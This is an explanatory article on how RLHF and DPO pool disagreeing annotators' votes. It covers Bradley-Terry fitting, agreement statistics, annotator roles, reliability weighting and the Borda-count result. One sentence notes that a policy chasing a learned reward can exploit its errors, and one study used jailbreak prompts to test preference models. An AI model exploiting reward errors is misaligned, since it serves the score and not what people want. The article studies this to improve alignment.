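# Modelling annotator disagreement in preference learning

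## How human comparisons become a reward

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows people, called annotators, two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and uses thousands of these choices to train the model to give answers people prefer. Annotators often disagree, but the usual methods still turn their judgements into one score per answer, as though they all shared a single opinion. Modelling annotator disagreement means representing the differences between annotators, in the data or in the trained model, instead of averaging them out.

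The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward that an engineer has defined. In RLHF, the reward comes from human feedback, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trace the method to two papers that independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. It suits language models because most people can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of a longer process today, in which developers also train models to imitate example answers and to solve problems whose results a program can check. RLHF mostly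 handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify and on which tastes can easily differ.

### From votes to a trained model

Lambert treats the recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as the canonical one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The annotators first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. Then, for each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The comparison data covered some 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most of the comparisons judged by only one annotator each.

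In the standard method, the developer combines the votes simply by pooling them into one list. Each entry holds a prompt, the answer someone preferred and the answer that person rejected. The later steps do not take into account who made each choice.

The developer fits a preference model, also called a reward model, to this list. It is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Fitting adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The fitted model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

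In the last stage the language model itself, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, a policy that chases it without restraint can end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy maximises

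average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate preference model. They use the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its reward, but they still pool annotators' votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO inherits the aggregation problem because it has no theory of whose preferences count.

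### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward to choices requires some rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by two statisticians. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that an annotator picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the probabilities. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the annotator picks A divided by the probability that the annotator picks B. To fit the preference model, the developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

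*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains how a better answer can lose under this model. An annotator perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the formula above follows exactly. Each annotator could choose this way with their own rewards, but the standard method uses the same r for every annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the probabilities are then the same no matter who supplies the label. The method therefore treats two annotators who choose differently as having the same underlying preference and differing only by chance.

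In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this the preference homogeneity assumption and find it in both RLHF and DPO. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), it rests on two earlier assumptions: that each person has any preference about the answers, and that the annotation task captures that preference.

Methods built on this assumption have worked well where annotators largely agree, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey otherwise critical of it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the assumption directly. They split their annotators into five groups, trained preference models on four groups at a time, and checked the predictions on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators outside the training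 data, compared with 72.4% for annotators in it, so most of what they had learned carried over from one group to another. But OpenAI had selected these annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the test is weak evidence about people in general.

### Majority labels, soft labels and agreement

When several annotators judge the same comparison, the developer has to decide what to keep from their votes. If seven out of ten choose A, the developer could keep the majority label, "A", which discards the other three votes, or the soft label, 0.7, which is the share who chose A. The majority label is the most common kind of consensus target, a single label or score that training treats as the right answer for every annotator.

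Training on a soft label gives a different reward from training on the majority label. If seven of ten annotators prefer one response, the soft label is 0.7, and the best fit is the reward gap at which the formula returns 70%. The majority label sets the target at 100%, which the formula approaches only as the gap grows without limit, so a vote of seven to three pushes the rewards apart as hard as a vote of ten to nothing. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems still use the majority vote and discard the other votes as noise.

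Some disagreement between annotators is noise. In the OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. We would expect this increase if voting cancels out lapses of attention, although both figures measure agreement with the researchers' own preferences.

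Both kinds of label are unreliable when there are few votes. The share of votes is an unbiased estimate of the share in the wider population, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence*. If 70% of a population prefers A, a random panel of three will still return a majority for B about 22% of the time, and a panel of two may tie. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a dataset in which two experts judged each pair of answers on a five-point scale. The experts gave different labels about half the time, and in those cases the "majority" label depended on the tie-breaking rule.

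The simplest measure of how far annotators agree is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators make the same choice. Its weakness is that people also match by luck: on a choice between two options, someone who answers at random will match anyone else half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if both annotators had chosen independently, each at their own usual rates:

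kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

If two annotators each judge 100 comparisons, pick A on 50 of them, and make the same choice on 80, their raw agreement is 80%. Chance alone would produce 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. If each instead picks A on 90 comparisons and they match on 84, raw agreement rises to 84%, but chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11.

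High raw agreement can also occur with a low kappa in real data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) measures agreement among four AI judges of legal answers using Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two judges. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources, but kappa was only 0.379 because the agreement expected by chance was 74.7%. For InstructGPT, the lower raw agreement of 72.6% would give a higher kappa, about 0.45, if chance agreement were 50%.

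### Two populations with the same votes

A developer can't tell from any of these statistics why annotators disagree. For example, a user might want help with a funeral speech. Of two answers, A and B, only A opens with a joke about the deceased. One hundred annotators each vote once.

In the first case, all 100 people lean toward the joke without being sure of it, and each would pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In the second case, 70 people like the joke and always pick A, while the other 30 find it tasteless and always pick B.

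The developer sees about 70 votes for A and 30 for B either way. In the first case, the count would vary by four or five votes between rounds. In the second, it would be exactly 70, but it would vary just as much as in the first if the annotators were drawn at random from a large population with the same two camps. Agreement statistics don't distinguish the cases either, since two random annotators make the same choice about 58% of the time in both.

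The preference model comes out the same too. Write p for the probability it gives to A. The fit that makes the votes most probable is the one that maximises 70 × ln(p) + 30 × ln(1 − p), which happens at p = 0.7. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

In the first case, the gap of 0.85 describes every annotator. In the second, it describes none of them, because seventy have a large gap in favour of A, thirty have a large gap in favour of B, and 0.85 reflects only the relative size of the two groups. The data don't show who cast each vote, which is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context. An even vote is just as ambiguous. Halpern and colleagues observe that, with one comparison per annotator, nobody can distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between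 strong and opposite preferences.

Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, but standard training data contains no such repeats. An annotator would repeat their earlier choice only 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Real annotators probably fall between the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them, about the rate expected if each person picked their favourite 80% of the time.

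The last stage of RLHF can greatly amplify this modest gap. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the ideal policy under the penalty described above multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85 / β). With β = 1, the policy writes A 70% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, the odds of A become about 4,800 to 1, so almost every speech includes the joke.

That outcome is reasonable for the first population, because everyone gets the answer they lean toward. In the second, thirty people almost never get the answer they would always have chosen. Collecting more votes from the first population brings the estimate closer to a value that all the annotators share, whereas the second has no shared value, so more votes only measure the sizes of the two camps more precisely. It is therefore questionable whether a developer should treat the second population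 like the first. One could argue that they should, because a single policy has to write something and 70 votes out of 100 are a majority in both cases.

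## What an annotator's judgement stands for and why annotators disagree

Whether 70 votes should override 30 depends on what the developer is asking the annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the designers' own judgement, give evidence, or hold authority over how the model behaves. A split vote means something different in each role, but developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

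### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. They should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. If three annotators in ten dissent, somebody has probably misjudged what the designers want, and the majority label is a reasonable guess at the designers' answer. This assumes that the designers agree with one another.

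Annotators who give evidence tell the designers something new, which may be a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine. When it is a fact, a split vote means that some annotators are wrong, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports using the majority label. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. But if annotators are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right, and adding annotators doesn't correct a mistake they all share. For hard questions, it makes more sense to look for expert annotators than to collect more votes.

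Annotators' judgements may instead be evidence of what a population thinks, for example whether people find it offensive when a model repeats the swear words in a popular song. A vote of seven to three is then an estimate of how opinion divides, and none of the ten annotators has to be wrong. The developer should keep the soft label, because a majority label would discard the division of opinion they set out to measure.

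When annotators have authority, their decisions bind the developer because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to commit in advance to accepting their decisions. A split vote is then a dispute for the panel to settle, usually by majority rule. Majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and each of them wins sometimes. A minority that loses every time has grounds for complaint, and the developer may need to give its votes extra weight. Few existing groups of annotators could claim this authority, since most are contractors or crowdworkers who were not chosen to represent anyone.

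Some combinations of roles are incoherent. A developer can't claim that annotators speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the designers. Coyne warns that this lets a company shift responsibility for a model's behaviour onto annotators who never really controlled it. Vague instructions cause a less obvious problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. If annotators interpret it differently, part of their disagreement is about what they were asked to judge.

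Coyne therefore recommends annotating each quality separately. The designers can decide on the model's tone, people with relevant knowledge can check its facts, and a representative panel can decide whether it should take a stance on a political controversy. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, which raises the same question about roles.

### Applying a rubric or giving an opinion

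The wording of the task strongly affects which role annotators play. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a rubric, from descriptive ones, which ask for their personal opinion. To test the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

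Pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time in the opinion group, 94% with the detailed guidelines and 73% with the short definition. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those simply asked for their opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Annotators with little guidance apparently fall back on their own views. A developer who asks for "the more harmless answer" and adds a sentence of explanation has therefore probably collected opinions, even if that was not the intention.

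The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people can apply the same guidelines in much the same way, but not that the guidelines are right about hate speech. This agreement may be enough for a social media company that wants a model to enforce its own policy, and each remaining disagreement is useful because it reveals either an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rubric. When the task is to give an opinion, a dissenting vote may be a sincere view or a mistake. Röttger and colleagues add that a low kappa on such a task measures how subjective the task is, and should not count against the annotators or the dataset.

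Rubrics fit the extension role, and requests for an opinion fit the study of a population or a panel with authority. But annotators may respond to consequences that the instructions don't mention. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged the same items in two ways. In one version, people judged whether an item had certain features, such as whether an outfit matched a description. In the other, they judged whether the item broke a rule against those features, such as a dress code. People were less willing to report a broken rule than the features that broke it, perhaps because they did not want to get anyone into trouble.

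### From noise to information

Researchers long treated disagreement as a defect in the labels. According to Fleisig and colleagues, dataset builders collected several labels for each item, blamed the differences on confusing tasks or on inexperienced and biased annotators, and averaged the labels. Aroyo and Welty challenged this practice in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which later researchers often cite for the view that disagreement can carry information. They use "crowd truth" to mean the whole distribution of labels, which replaces the single correct label. In 2021 Basile and colleagues named the growing movement the "perspectivist turn". Perspectivists keep the individual labels and try to learn from the variation.

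Fleisig and colleagues argue that the word "bias" has two meanings. An annotator whose ratings are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the text concerns a community that only this annotator belongs to, the average may reflect the other annotators' prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues also cite disagreements on tasks that look purely factual. For example, image annotators in Venezuela made apparent errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

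Perspectivism still needs a way to remove careless work without removing dissent, and Fleisig and colleagues regard this as one of its main unsolved problems. A split vote can have at least five causes. An annotator may make an error, such as not reading the answer. The task may be ambiguous, so that annotators answer different questions. Annotators may differ in taste, as when one likes long answers and another likes short ones, or in values, as when they disagree about what a model should refuse to discuss. An annotator may also have no settled preference and might choose differently tomorrow. Developers can correct errors and rewrite ambiguous questions, but more checking will not remove differences in taste or values.

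### What divides annotators in two preference datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in two datasets of answers to mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

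The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
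| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Ambiguity was also common. Given the request "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Refusals divided annotators far more often in MultiPref than in the other dataset, so the causes of disagreement vary a good deal by dataset.

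Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotators' mistakes, and they show that standard preference models miss the difference between contested and uncontested pairs. Their evidence for the causes of disagreement is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The "errors" in the table are errors in the models' answers, which some annotators overlook or forgive. No category covers an annotator who clicked carelessly, so the method could not have found many such cases. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but it may not be the actual one. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed with a kappa of only about 0.6.

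### No settled preference

Annotators can differ in taste and values only if they have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have none. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

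PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, contains similar cases. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response with no preference behind it. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The annotator may have found the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Of the 44 such repeats they examined, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they chose these 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common either kind is.

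Ghafouri and colleagues roughly estimated how often people rate equivalent prompts differently, using harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people were asked to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

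They also compared more and less consistent annotators. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, the two halves would have had similar averages. A developer who drops the inconsistent annotators therefore raises the average harm rating as well as making it more precise.

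The paper's best-known figure is that this filter flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, but based on the appendix, the rate appears to be about 11%. In simulated panels of five, the majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when only the consistent annotators voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent ones did. The 18.6% appears to add the two together (28 of 150), although only the first count measures the filter's effect.

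Even 11% is probably too high for ordinary data. PluriHarms over-sampled borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels. On such prompts a small shift in ratings can change the majority, so any random half of the annotators would give a different majority on a few of them. The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. The prompts are designed to differ in severity, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme can look as inconsistent as someone who answers at random. This might explain part of the 13-point gap, if the supposedly inconsistent annotators are the ones who let mild requests pass.

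These doubts are about how often annotators lack a preference, and the repeated greeting is still good evidence that they sometimes do. But repeating questions won't catch every problem. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will disagree with one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive", and both will pass any test of consistency.

### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice can produce a split vote between people who don't disagree. Two annotators who find both answers acceptable might pick different ones when the task makes them choose. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in a study of 20 Malaysians selected to cover several ethnic groups and ages. The prompts dealt with local topics such as religion and language policy. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers and could accept any number of them.

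On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted the same two or more answers. A method that keeps only one winner would discard an answer that a majority had accepted. On 44 prompts no answer had a clear lead, so the winner would have depended on the tie-breaking rule.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers and how easily an answer could get two votes out of three. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If every vote had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted answer. When Chua and colleagues required all three votes, the share fell from 79% to 21.5%.

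The study therefore gives little evidence that distinct cultural viewpoints lay behind the extra answers. The researchers acknowledge that twenty people can't represent Malaysia. They also assigned prompts at random, so a question about one region could go to three people from elsewhere. But participants did accept more than one answer 70% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden, though they may still have preferred one of those answers.

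### Disagreement as poor work

Many researchers still attribute much disagreement to unreliable labelling, and they have a reasonable case. In PRISM, one annotator gave 91 out of 100 to an answer that merely repeated the user's words. That score seems unlikely to reflect a perspective worth preserving. If a developer counts every vote equally, careless annotators influence the model as much as careful ones.

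Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, weight votes by each annotator's estimated reliability. They build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and they use the same two datasets as Zhang and colleagues. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. Their algorithm estimates the true preferences from the votes, then estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match those preferences. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who often disagrees with the estimated preferences has less influence on the result.

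Contested pairs also get less weight in training. The method gives each pair an agreement score of 1 minus the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote scores 1, a four-to-one vote about 0.28 and a three-to-two vote about 0.03. Another formula converts these scores into training weights of roughly 0.88, 0.64 and 0.51 if its scaling constant is 1. The method drops pairs that it infers to be ties, which make up 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, compared with 12% of each under ordinary voting.

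The method improved 32 of the 36 benchmark scores that Huang and colleagues report, across two language models and three training methods. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, a small Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on one benchmark. These gains are evidence that contested labels can make training worse. But a benchmark with one winner per comparison can't show whether people with minority preferences got answers they liked. HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identifiers, so the researchers had to treat all labels at the same position in the list as if they came from one person.

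Assuming a true preference works when annotators are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts, but it causes problems when they differ in taste or values. In the earlier example of the funeral speech, the thirty people who always reject the joke are consistent, yet a reliability model could wrongly rate them as bad annotators. Huang and colleagues say they intend the true preference as a statistical summary, not as the only correct answer. Training still pushes the model toward that summary and away from the views of annotators who reject it.

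*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate carelessness from real disagreement. Its model assumes that each group of annotators, such as an age group, has its own correct label for each item. An annotator either gives the group's label or, with some probability, ignores the item and answers by habit. The model therefore treats someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group as competent, and someone who agrees with neither as less credible.

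In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, which real ones won't. Recovering the labels of small groups also takes a lot of data. In a further simulation, five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of the true labels of a group that made up 30% of annotators, but for a group of 10%, even fifteen votes were enough to recover only 89%.

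The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on the cleaned labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted the spread of opinion within each group. For politeness, NUTMEG beat the alternatives when annotators were grouped by age, gender or education, but not by race. For offensiveness, it made no significant difference. The available groups did not capture the difference between people who object to friendly swearing and people who don't. The method can protect dissent only if the developer has grouped annotators by traits that correspond to their disagreements.

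### Two contested answers

Annotators can disagree even on a factual question, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, which Chua and colleagues use as an illustration. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who answer "1957" and "1963" may both know this history but have different events in mind. Condorcet's theorem does not justify trusting the majority here, because the minority is not making random mistakes. If most annotators think of 1957, collecting more votes will only make that date look more certain. A soft label of 0.8 for 1957 would be a fair estimate of the share of people who have that date in mind, but not of the probability that it is correct.

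The disagreement comes mainly from an ambiguous question, and an answer that gives both dates and explains them would remove most of it. Some might remain, because a reader from Sabah could object to an answer that treats 1963 as less important than the country's real beginning. That objection is partly a conflict of values about whose history should take priority. The designers could settle it with a rubric or leave it to a representative panel. Reliability weighting would be risky, because annotators who regularly take the 1963 view could lose influence over every other question too. NUTMEG could preserve both dates if the developer grouped annotators by region, but probably not if it grouped them by age.

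The other case comes from MultiPref, where a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says that physical discipline is never acceptable, and the other lists methods. Zhang and colleagues classify the disagreement under safety refusals, which describes how the answers differ but not why annotators chose differently. Some may think that hitting an animal is wrong, while others may think that it doesn't work, which is a factual claim. Someone who pictures a tug on a lead may see no reason to refuse, and someone else may just dislike being lectured by a chatbot.

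How the developer should use the votes depends on what it wants to know. If it already has a policy against such advice, annotators who prefer the list have misapplied the policy, and the developer can overrule them. If it wants to know whether the advice would injure an animal, a vet's judgement should count for more than a crowdworker's. If it wants to know how many people would find the list offensive, it should count everyone's vote equally and measure the share who do. A representative panel might be the right group to decide whether the model should give such advice at all. A single vote on which answer is better mixes these questions, and no later analysis can fully separate them. The developer would learn more by asking annotators separately whether the advice is harmful and whether the model should give it.

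## What a single reward learns from divided annotators

A preference model turns annotators' votes into one number per answer, even when the annotators answer different questions or hold different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what that number represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the preference model's input. This includes who the annotator is, the day of the week, and, if a developer pools votes cast under different instructions, which instructions the annotator was given.

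Formally, u(a, z) is the utility of answer a, meaning how much someone values it, when the hidden context is z. If z stands for the annotator, u(a, z) is that annotator's own utility. Each comparison draws a new z at random, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. Random error fits this scheme too, because a momentary lapse can be part of z. With unlimited data, the developer learns only

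p(a, b) = the probability, over all values of z, that an annotator picks a over b.

The fitted reward r(a) has no z in it, so it has to combine all the contexts somehow.

### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry fit combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. One answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

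The proof starts from the best-fitting rewards, where changing any single reward can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer a,

sum over rivals c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over rivals c of p(a, c),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is the number of rivals the model expects a to beat, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data. The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but each answer's total has to match. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself. The left side becomes the same increasing function for every answer, evaluated at that answer's reward. An answer with a higher total must therefore have a higher reward.

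The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and an unrestricted reward function, which can give any answer any score. (A small penalty on large rewards ensures that a best fit exists.) Real preference models meet these conditions only roughly, since they are neural networks that learn from a few comparisons per prompt. Shirali and colleagues show that the reward implied by a DPO policy also follows the Borda count.

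Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately created hidden context in a dataset where annotators had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer showed which standard applied. They then tested preference models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

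### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' votes. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 units because the grant helps them afford college. Mentioning the grant then changes average utility by

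0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

But 80% of the votes go to the answer that leaves the grant out, so its reward is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The votes and the rewards would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 units to each low-income student instead of 10.

Training then exaggerates the majority's lead, as it did with the funeral speech. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this as a general effect of RLHF on conflicting preferences. With the same weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a starting model equally likely to mention the grant or not, the odds against mentioning it become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

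Random error in the votes carries a little information about how strongly people feel. If each user followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities above, the well-off users would vote to leave the grant out only 73% of the time, and the others almost never would. Leaving it out would then get 58% of all votes, so the reward gap would shrink to 0.34 but still favour leaving it out. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from an option, and the fit favours that option however much the other 30% lose.

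Aouad and colleagues also derive how the standard fit weights people when utilities are linear in an answer's features and those features follow a normal distribution. The fit averages everyone's utilities after multiplying each person's by the variance of that person's choices. People who are nearly certain of their choices have little variance, so they get less weight. As a person's preferences get stronger, the weight shrinks while the utilities it multiplies grow, and the product levels off above zero. Extremely strong preferences therefore have limited but nonzero influence under this formula, although the researchers conclude that the fit entirely ignores people who hold them. Low-income students in the Pell Grant example also keep some influence, because each still has one vote.

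### When the majority's favourite loses

With only two answers, the one with more votes always gets the higher reward, but this may not hold with three. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
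| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average and so gets the highest reward. Solving the equations in the proof gives B a reward 0.31 above A's and C a reward 1.24 below A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that annotators will pick B over A 58% of the time, although 60% prefer A. More data won't correct this, because no three rewards can reproduce all three results.

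B gets the top reward only because C appears often enough in the comparisons. Without C, A would get the higher reward. If the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, and draws A and B equally often, B gets the top reward only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the rewards that groups of respondents would assign to the answer options, then calculated Borda rankings under different sampling rates. Uneven sampling could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change it. The respondents never compared the options in pairs, so these figures depend on the model the researchers used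 to estimate the rewards.

B may still be the better answer. It is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of annotators put A last. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice and 0 from their last. A's average utility is then 0.6, and B's average is higher if the 60% who prefer A get a utility of more than a third from B. The rankings don't show whether they do.

### Why annotators gain by misreporting

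Annotators who know how the fit works can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. In the example above, B leads because A's supporters honestly say that they prefer B to C. If just over a third of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would get the highest reward. B's supporters couldn't lower A's average in the same way, because they already rank A last.

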